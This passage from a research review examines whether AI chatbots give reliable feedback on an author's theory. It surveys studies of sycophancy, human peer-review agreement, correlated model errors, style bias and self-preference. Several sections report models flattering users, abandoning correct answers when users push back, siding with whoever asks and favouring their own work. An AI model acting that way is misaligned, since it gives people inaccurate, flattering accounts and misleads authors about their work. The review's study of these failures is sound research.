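| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |

Memory profiles had the largest effect on three of the models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the increase. Invented chats with no information about the user also raised the rate for some models, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

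The students' chats covered everyday topics unrelated to the conflicts, whereas the engineer's chats are about the theory under review. This difference seems to matter. In a second part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4's and GPT 4.1 Mini's explanations of political topics moved towards a student's views only if the model could infer those views from the chats. Weeks of chats about one theory make the author's view of it easy to infer.

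Whether an author uses a chat app or a programming interface also matters. Researchers mostly use programming interfaces, while most authors use chat apps, which often add their own instructions and features. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same posts about personal conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. They counted four behaviors, including softening criticism, accepting the user's description of events and siding with whichever party was asking. ChatGPT showed these behaviors in 81.6% of cases in the app and 63.6% through the programming interface. The figures were 63.8% and 45.4% for Claude, and 57.4% and 47.1% for Gemini.

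DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with 60.5% in the app and 68.3% through the programming interface. The difference was largest in a test that presented the same conflict from each side. Through the programming interface, DeepSeek told both parties they were not at fault in 82.3% of conflicts, compared with 43.0% in the app. Every conversation was new and had only one user message, so the differences come from the products, not chat history. Tests through programming interfaces may therefore understate the flattery that users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini receive, even in a new session.

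### Changes of tone and changes of substance

A review can become warmer without becoming less accurate. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, tried to measure the two separately. They gave a model summaries of four statistical results and asked for an interpretation under four different instructions, with 30 replies for each combination. A second model compared every reply with the correct interpretation. The shares of replies with a wrong conclusion were:

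| Result in the data | Neutral request | "Completely honest" request | Search for positive signs | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect explained by another factor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Good evidence of no effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| A study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Tone changed much more easily than conclusions. The search for positive signs altered the tone of 90% of replies about the well-supported null result, but none of their conclusions. This matters for the engineer's introduction because words such as "rigorous" and "original" are part of a review's tone, which changes most easily. Specific statements about what the data or the algebra shows are harder to change, at least when the evidence is clear.

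The model's conclusions also changed when the evidence was unclear, though not always in a favorable direction. When asked to find positive signs in the study that was too small, the model mostly declined to report an effect. It wrongly reported a reliable null result instead, although the data could not settle the question.

Balani and Panda used only one summary for each type of result, so the percentages describe four examples, not statistical reports in general. The labels for tone are also less reliable than those for conclusions. The judging model was supposed to give the tone label only to replies that reached the right conclusion, but it gave both labels to almost every brutal reply about the real effect.

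### Whether agreement is reasonable updating

A model can be right to agree with a user, because the user may have information the model lacks, and a good reviewer should change its verdict in response to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a failure within this useful process, in which the model gives the user's word too much weight.

Several of their results support this view. The newer models followed a source more often when the prompt gave that source a better record of accuracy. They also deferred to the user about as much when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if the model is trying to please a reader. When Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in the two small models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

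*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three collections of human ratings, the replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average than the others, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on these ratings may therefore reward agreement in some situations without teaching models to flatter everybody.

Reasonable updating can't explain all of these changes, however. Shapira and colleagues also tried prompts that expressed a wish but gave no evidence, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned a correct answer in 57.7% of these cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 73.6%. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a model's judgement of someone's conduct depended on whether that person was reading the reply, which shouldn't affect the judgement either.

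The explanation for deference on factual questions may also not apply to praise. Removing the 1,000 weights reduced that deference but did not consistently reduce positive feedback on users' work. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of sycophancy may have different causes.

The cause matters less to someone reading the engineer's paper than to a developer. Even if the chatbot had good reason to trust the author, its approval then partly repeats the author's opinion, which the reader already knew.

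### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to present the work as someone else's. Wang and colleagues found that every model agreed less with third-person claims, and Li and colleagues obtained far more criticism when the narrator was a stranger. Pretending to dislike the paper is not a good alternative, because Sharma and colleagues found that this biases feedback in the other direction. Third-person evaluation can also be too critical to be informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 94% of the narrators to be in the wrong, while Qwen2.5-7B judged 58% of them that way.

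Starting a new session with memory switched off is a sensible first step because it removes the increases in flattery that Jain and colleagues measured. Much flattery can still remain, since the rates without context ranged from 30% to 73%.

BrokenMath found that it helped to tell a model to check a statement before trying to prove it. The instruction reduced DeepSeek V3.1's rate of "proving" false statements by 34.4 percentage points, to about 36%. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 55.5% to 43.7%. A system that checked its own work repeatedly and was also warned about sycophancy lowered it to 32.1%. Training Qwen3-4B on thousands of good responses lowered it only to 50.9%. Asking models to state their confidence barely helped.

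General instructions to be less agreeable had mixed results. Shapira and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing, which cut the rate at which it gave in to the user from 57.7% to 4.3%. But when the user gave a reason for the wrong answer, the rate fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%, even though the reasons were as empty as "the relevant principle points to" that answer. Theorists nearly always give reasons, so the second result is more worrying for them.

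The same instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 57.0% to 35.9%. It also made the model's feedback on arguments much less positive, from 54.5% to 13.6% on Sharma and colleagues' metric, which doesn't measure whether the new criticism was fair. Among the newer models, those that resisted users more also resisted good evidence more. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of those suggestions were correct.

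The clearest case of excessive harshness comes from Balani and Panda's experiment, where the brutal instruction told the model to look only for weaknesses. The model wrongly doubted the real effect in 29 of 30 replies and rightly rejected the apparent effect in all 30, so its rejection was almost no evidence against a result (a likelihood ratio of about 1.03). With either the neutral request or the request for complete honesty, the model told the same two results apart perfectly. An author who wants criticism does better to ask for an accurate assessment than a harsh one.

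### "My paper" against "a stranger's paper"

None of these experiments used alignment papers. Sharma and colleagues used the closest design, comparing "I wrote the argument" with "I did not write the argument", but they measured how positive the feedback was, not which flaws it identified. Li and colleagues did measure a change of verdict, but the verdicts were about people's conduct and opinions.

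A direct test would take a set of alignment papers, add a copy of each with one essential step broken, and submit every version to the model both as the user's own work and as a stranger's. If the model reported the broken step equally often either way, authorship would be affecting only the tone. If it reported the step less often to the supposed author, the author's presence would be keeping errors out of the review. The unbroken papers are needed because a model that raised more objections to a stranger's work might just be raising more false ones.

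## Studies of agreement among reviewers

Human reviewers often disagree about a paper even when they don't know who wrote it and have nobody to please. The best measurements come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as the conference's chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the larger 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

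| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

A disagreement rate of 23% sounds low, but committees that reject more than three quarters of papers will agree on many rejections by luck. In 2021 the average acceptance rate for these papers was 22.7%. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree about 35.1% of the time:

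2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351

A committee that rejected every paper would have disagreed with the two sets of real decisions on 23.4% and 22.1% of papers, about as often as those two sets disagreed with each other.

In 2021, if one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it 49.4% of the time, compared with 14.9% if the first committee rejected it. One acceptance therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 as evidence that a second committee would also accept the paper.

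Some of the disagreement was about papers that could reasonably have gone either way. The disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if borderline decisions count as agreeing with their neighbours. However, in 24 cases the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. The 23.0% rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

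Authors were not obviously better judges than reviewers. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors, and the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance when the actual rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time.

Disagreement among human reviewers probably did not change much between 2017 and 2025. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. The estimates for those years are between 20% and 25%, with no clear trend. They may be too low, since Huang found that the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the measured rate was 26.6%.

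### Correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. As with the LMCA scores, a constant difference in generosity between reviewers does not affect the correlation.

Krippendorff's alpha does count such differences. It also works when papers have different numbers of reviewers. The formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

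An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that reviewers agree no more than if their scores were shuffled among the papers, and a negative value means they agree even less. On a rating scale, large gaps between scores lower alpha more than small ones. For the accept or reject decisions of 2021, alpha is about 1 − 0.230 / 0.351, or 0.34. A common rule is not to rely on ratings with an alpha below 0.667.

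To see where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts. The part that a paper's reviewers shared had a variance of 1.28, each reviewer's general leniency had 0.24, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the particular paper had 1.27. After a correction for leniency, the expected correlation between two reviewers is

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50

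Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part the paper's objective quality, but the calculation can't show that it is quality. If every reviewer liked long reference lists, the shared part would include that preference too. They give a similar example, in which two committees that chose papers by the number of references would be consistent without being correct.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among accepted papers, the two had almost no correlation (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. However, citations measure attention more than soundness, and any correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are more alike.

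### Models beside human panels

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. They calculated alpha for the human reviewers' ratings, then added one model to the panel and calculated it again:

| Panel | Alpha at ICLR | Alpha at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Humans and GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Humans and OpenReviewer | 0.32 | 0.22 |
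| Humans and Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Humans and Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Humans and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 agreed with the panels about as well as another human would have. OpenReviewer, a small model trained on conference reviews, did almost as well. DeepSeek-V3 lowered agreement the most because it gave nearly every paper an 8. Every value in the table, including those for humans alone, is far below 0.667.

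The 0.36 measures the agreement of a whole panel that includes GPT-5, not how well GPT-5 agreed with a typical human. GPT-5's small advantage came mostly from older papers. Adding it to the panel raised alpha by 0.023 for ICLR 2021 but by only 0.004 for ICLR 2025. For NeurIPS, the increase was 0.077 in 2022 and 0.005 or less from 2023 onwards. One possible reason is that GPT-5's training data included some of the older papers and their public reviews.

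Because human reviewers' scores are noisy, a model could also agree with them as well as they agree with each other and still be far from a perfect judge. Suppose a judge could see exactly the part of a paper's score that all reviewers share. With the 2014 variances, this judge's scores would have a correlation of √0.50, or 0.71, with those of a single reviewer, compared with 0.50 between two human reviewers. The shared part may also include shared tastes, so a model could match the panel by learning what reviewers like without learning to tell whether an argument is sound.

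Żurawicki and colleagues compared each model's ratings under two prompts and found that the prompt mattered much more for the weaker models. GPT-5's two sets of ratings agreed fairly well for ICLR papers (an alpha of 0.76) and less well for NeurIPS papers (0.47). The other four models had alphas near or below zero, so their scores depended more on the prompt's wording than on the paper.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared reviews by newer models with ICLR 2026's decisions on 300 papers about similar topics. The conference had accepted a third of them as talks (the highest grade) and a third as posters, and had rejected the rest. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and no web search.

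All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude both had a median score of 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6, so its median for rejected papers equalled the other two models' median for accepted ones. None of the models scored talks significantly higher than posters, although the average human scores clearly separated them, with a median of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

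This comparison favours the humans. The people who chose the talks had read the human reviews, so the human scores helped determine the grades they appear to predict. The human score was also an average over several reviewers, while each model reviewed a paper once. Independent human committees also do badly at this task. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two sets of committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. The models' failure to separate talks from posters is therefore weak evidence against them, but their success at separating accepted from rejected papers shows that their scores contain some of the information in human judgements.

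*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used a detector's labels for ICLR 2026 reviews, about 21% of which the detector classed as fully AI-generated. Among 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time. The figure for AI-generated reviews was 71%, and guessing would give 50%. The people who decided which papers to accept may have trusted reviews less if they looked machine-written, which would widen this gap.

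### Consistency from shared bias

Models can be more consistent than people. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, tested this with a procedure modelled on the NeurIPS experiments. A model reviewed papers using a fixed list of criteria, then judged which of two papers was better, for up to 20,000 pairs. A rating system like those used in chess ranked the papers from these judgments, and the top 25% counted as accepted. Zhao and colleagues compared decisions between four models from OpenAI and Google, and between two runs of each model.

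Models from the same company disagreed least, and many pairs from different companies also disagreed less than the human committees had. But some pairs from different companies disagreed on more than 37.5% of papers, the rate expected if two rankings each accept a random 25%.

The procedure made consistency easier than it was for the human committees. The ranking averaged out much of the noise in single judgements, and the criteria came from an automated search for questions whose answers predict citations. Running one model twice is also more like asking the same committee again than asking a new one. But Zhao and colleagues report that papers with higher ratings were more likely to have been accepted, which is better evidence of validity than the consistency.

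A numerical example shows how reviewers can agree more and be less accurate. Suppose each score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the paper's quality, a bias that all reviewers of one type share, and the individual reviewer's noise. With invented variances:

| | Quality | Shared bias | Noise | Correlation between two reviewers | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
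| Models | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The models in this example agree almost perfectly because they respond to the same irrelevant features, such as confident prose or familiar section headings. Averaging more reviews would make the human average more accurate, since individual noise cancels out, but it would not reduce the bias the models share.

Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Noise in the human scores can't easily explain the lower figure, because with the 2014 variances a perfect judge's scores would correlate at about 0.71 with even one reviewer's. The models evidently share something that human reviewers do not. It may be a bias or a real aspect of quality that people overlook, and agreement statistics can't show which.

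Some of the points the AI reviewers shared were generic, and two reviews can easily agree on a question that suits any paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

### What it means when several AIs agree

Favourable reviews from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may all contain the same mistake, even though the models come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied shared errors on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did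 more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

Kohli measured the correlation that the effective-number formula needs. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth

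9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority answer when at least one dissented. But if their errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right about 99.98% of the time.

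Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two chatbot answers about 92% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Because their correlation was 0.56, the three models are equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. If each approval has a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the earlier example, approval by all three would raise a 1% base rate to about 4.5%, whereas three independent approvals would raise it to 21%.

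Adding weaker models made a group more independent and slightly more accurate. Errors by leading models and by small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.83 independent judges instead of 1.88. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, although GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. On a second set of answers, the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time and those three 68.0%. Including weak chatbots in an author's list can therefore help, even though each of their opinions is less reliable.

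*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests that the errors correlate because the models have similar training data, later training on human feedback and basic design. The correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

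Changing the type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different kind of model, at marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The cause could be shared training data, a tendency in every model to read the criteria too literally, or disagreement among the human markers who set the standard.

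Extra reviews are more useful for their objections than for their verdicts. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) counted how many problems pairs of ICLR reviews had in common, as a share of the shorter list. The average rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Among reviews of the same paper, two that a detector flagged as machine-written or machine-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Even so, a third review in 2027 added an average of 5.5 problems that the other two had not mentioned, down from 6.1 the year before.

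Some of the extra problems will not be real, but the author can check them. If five models all call a theory "rigorous", their agreement may be little more informative than one opinion, but their lists of objections could identify several different errors in it. The author would learn more by combining the lists and answering each objection than by counting the approvals.

### From conference papers to amateur theories

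Agreement statistics depend on how much the papers differ in quality. Most conference submissions come from trained researchers, whereas amateur theories probably range from careful arguments to nonsense. If the shared variance in the 2014 scores were four times as large and personal opinion varied by the same amount, the correlation between two reviewers would rise from 0.50 to 0.80. Equally skilled reviewers would agree more because their cases were easier, so high agreement that a theory is poor would be unsurprising.

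Identifying the few sound theories could remain hard. Committees at NeurIPS in 2021 disagreed 35% less than they would have by chance about which papers to accept, but only 8% less about which 3% deserved talks or other special presentations. If sound theories are as rare among amateur submissions as the 1% in the earlier examples, a reviewer has to find a similarly small fraction. The comparison is imperfect because committees also choose talks based on what will interest a broad audience.

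Experimental papers and alignment arguments also have different weaknesses. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that model reviews criticized missing comparisons with existing methods more often than human reviews did. That criticism is useful for an experimental paper, but a theory of why AI systems would resist shutdown may have no experiment to compare. Conference reviewers also judge novelty and importance and can reject a sound paper, so a model that predicts their decisions may not be assessing soundness.

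The evidence that models share errors is more likely to carry over to alignment theories. Kohli found that nine models were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones on every task and prompt tested, and Baumann and colleagues found substantial agreement between models on whole papers. But the exact correlation for alignment theories is unknown, and none of these studies had alignment researchers and models independently review the same amateur theories. The closest evidence is from LMCA, whose expert raters agreed with each other more than models agreed with them, but they were rating short critiques written by someone else.

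## Experiments on wording, revision and machine-written text

If several models score a certain style of prose highly, their reviews of a paper can agree without reflecting the quality of its argument. Researchers test for this by rewording the paper without changing its argument. If the scores measure the argument, they should stay about the same.

### Confident and cautious wording

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, in four styles. One version imitated the vocabulary and sentence patterns of native English writers and another imitated those of non-native writers, both without grammatical mistakes. A confident version used more boosters, words that stress certainty, such as "clearly". A cautious version used many more hedges, such as "appears" and "tends to". The researchers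 told Claude to keep the scope and evidence of every claim the same.

Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The last column gives the standard deviation of a model's scores when it reviewed the same paper ten times:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores (confident, cautious) | Spread between repeated reviews |
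|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 | 0.85 |

All six models preferred the confident version, but none had a statistically significant preference between the native and non-native versions. The second result is credible because the same method did detect a preference when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to give weight to linguistic style. Those models then favoured the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

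The average effect of confident wording was no larger than the ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper, but confident wording can still change verdicts. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 21.0% of papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one, so confident wording raised its pass rate by about 18 percentage points. If the reviewer from the earlier examples, which approves 60% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones, gained 18 points on both, the likelihood ratio of its approval would fall from 3 to about 2 (0.78 / 0.38).

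Heavy hedging seems to lower review scores more than extra confidence raises them. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. A writer who already hedges as little as a typical conference paper does therefore has little to gain from sounding more confident.

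Hedges can change the meaning of a claim as well as its style, however. "AI systems may resist shutdown" is much easier to defend than "AI systems will resist shutdown". The cautious versions scored lowest of the four styles on an automatic check of factual consistency, which suggests that some of the added hedges changed the meaning. A reviewer can also reasonably take heavy hedging as a sign that the author's evidence is weak. But a model that marks hedges down could encourage someone making a conceptual argument to replace a claim that their reasons support with a stronger one that they don't.

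The written comments were also more positive about the confident versions' methodology, theory and contribution, as well as their presentation. Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed most closely with human reviewers, but it also had the most lopsided preference for confident wording.

### Revising a paper to suit its reviewer

Authors often go beyond changing the tone and ask a model to revise the paper in response to a review. Baumann and colleagues did this once for each of 60 ICLR papers, at about 25 cents a paper. The rewrites included no new experiments, yet scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across three reviewing models. Many of the edits added words such as "robust" and "consistent". Others added hedges, so hedging evidently doesn't always lower scores. The more substantial edits were mostly new interpretations that the experiments did not support.

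Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, ran ten rounds of review and revision on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences. They tried three editing settings. One allowed only cosmetic edits, another (the default) neither invited nor forbade deeper changes, and the last allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, including invented evidence. As a control, they also had the model review the unedited papers ten times. The shares of papers whose score had changed by the end were:

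| Setting | Higher score | Same score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
| Default | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
| Any edits | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% |

The abstract's main figure, higher scores for 36% of papers, comes from the cosmetic setting. But 27% of papers got a higher score with no edits, so a rise was only about 1.3 times as likely after ten rounds of cosmetic editing as it was by chance. The engineer could truthfully write that the paper's score improved over ten rounds of review, but a reader would learn very little from that.

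Papers that human reviewers had rejected gained more from cosmetic edits, with 42% rising and 19% falling. Letting the model change anything worked less well than limiting it to cosmetic edits. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that edits to the method may have introduced contradictions, and that the model's safety training may have kept it from inventing much evidence.

The default setting used a prompt adapted from Baumann and colleagues' prompt but produced no significant gain, possibly in part because Hatzel and colleagues had removed instructions that could lead to deeper changes. The models also differed. Baumann and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 as editors, while *Review Arcade* used one small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, as both editor and reviewer.

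When the same model revises and reviews a paper, the gains may not carry over to a different reviewer. Baumann and colleagues offer some evidence that they can, since rewrites by GPT models also raised Claude's scores, although GPT reviewers' scores tended to rise more. An author who stops revising at the first good score also benefits from luck, as an author would by asking repeatedly for approval.

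A model reviewer's score can conflict with its written review. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that model reviewers sometimes flagged integrity problems and still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

### Higher scores for machine-written papers

A chatbot may have written most of the engineer's paper, so it matters whether models favour machine-written text in general. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions. For each one, a system built on DeepSeek models wrote a paper on the same keywords, predicting its experimental results instead of running experiments. To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues did not let the system claim larger improvements than the matching human paper reported.

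All three reviewing models gave the machine-written papers higher average scores, by 0.33 points out of 10 with GPT-5.5, 0.17 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.14 with Gemini-3.1-Pro. Even with gaps this small, the share of papers that passed rose from 47% to 56% with GPT-5.5 and from 47% to 71% with Gemini. A paper with no real experiments behind it should not do better than one with real results, but a reviewer who sees only the text may be unable to tell them apart.

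Human judges did not share the models' preference for machine-written papers. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the models had favoured the machine-written paper most and showed them to people with graduate training in computer science, without saying who wrote each paper. Of 30 judgements, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the machine-written one and 3 were ties. A split of 17 to 10 could easily be chance, so this is not good evidence that the human papers were better. But if the large gaps in the models' scores reflected quality, people should have clearly preferred the machine-written papers, so the result does count against the models' verdict. However, these were the most extreme pairs, where the models were most likely to be wrong, and people might have agreed with the models more often on the other 85.

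DeepSeek models wrote the papers, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured them more than DeepSeek's own reviewer did, so the preference was not simply for text from a model's own family. Someone who has written a theory with one company's chatbot therefore can't assume that another company's chatbot will judge the prose neutrally. Light editing by a model also raised the scores of human papers. When a model polished 40% of the text without changing the reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

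Li and colleagues paired papers about failures, risks and limitations with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same score from human reviewers. Language models scored the first group 0.31 to 0.48 points lower, and six rounds of review, with revisions in between, did not close the gap. Many alignment arguments are about why a method will fail, so a mediocre score for one may partly reflect its subject. But the papers in this comparison were mostly empirical, and nobody has repeated it with conceptual arguments.

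### Models that review their own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output over other work of equal or better quality. A model that writes the best answer and then ranks it first has judged correctly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out in its survey of earlier work that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified another source of confusion. Earlier studies had counted how often a model preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. But a model that got a question wrong probably finds that question hard, and may judge any answer to it badly. Their control replaces the model's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

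self-preference = rate of choosing its own wrong answer − rate of choosing another model's wrong answer

On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Across 16 mostly older models, difficulty in judging explained an average of 89.6% of what earlier methods measured as self-preference. Some real bias remained, as with Gemma 2 9B, which favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on a set of open-ended requests.

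This correction should not reassure the engineer much. If the chatbot supplied a faulty equation because it misunderstood the problem, it will probably misunderstand it again when reviewing the paper. The error stays in the paper whether the chatbot approves it because of bias or because of the same misunderstanding. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Using another model may remove the bias but not the mistake, because models share so many of their errors.

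Studies disagree about whether hiding the author's identity helps. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside models ranked the same answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside models did, even when the names were hidden. Showing the names made the gap about 8% smaller. The models also favoured answers from another model in their own family about as much as their own, so a model from the same family as the one that wrote a theory is a poor source of a second opinion on it.

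Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found nearly the opposite. They had models rate selections instead of written answers, which removed differences in style. Self-preference disappeared when the selections were unlabelled. But labelling a selection as the model's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of its actual source.

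The two results are compatible if models respond both to familiar prose and to being told that the work is theirs. The engineer's chatbot gets both cues in the original conversation, where the equations appear in its own replies. A new session removes the second cue but leaves the familiar prose. The engineer could make the prose less familiar by writing out the argument in their own words before asking for a review, which would also show whether they understand it.

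Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Recent models may also still struggle to judge research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Epoch AI's tasks for models include planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026), which is more like writing a theory than a reading test is. A model that cannot plan research well may also miss flaws in its own plan.

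### Real improvement or a better fit to the reviewer

A higher score after revision may also be deserved. Reviews exist partly to improve papers, and authors who used Google's Paper Assistant Tool fixed real errors because of it. Clearer writing is also valuable because it helps readers find flaws in the argument.

Li and colleagues compared 22 original papers with their revisions to see whether the papers had really improved. They listed 230 complaints that appeared in reviews of the original but not of the revision. Of these, 56 asked for things that rewriting can't supply, such as new baselines. Human annotators found that the revision had dealt with 81 of the other 174, or 47%. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the higher scores, and the 81 repairs are a real benefit. But the other 149 complaints, almost two thirds of the total, disappeared from the reviews without being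 resolved. Reviews vary from run to run, so an objection's absence from the next review doesn't show that the author has answered it.

Baumann and colleagues answer the case for revision by noting that their rewrites changed only the text, added no new experiments, and were aimed at the reviewer's preferences. This reply is weaker for conceptual work because the text contains the whole argument. Narrowing a definition or answering a counterexample changes only words but can make an unsound argument sound. A count of edited words therefore can't show whether a conceptual paper improved.

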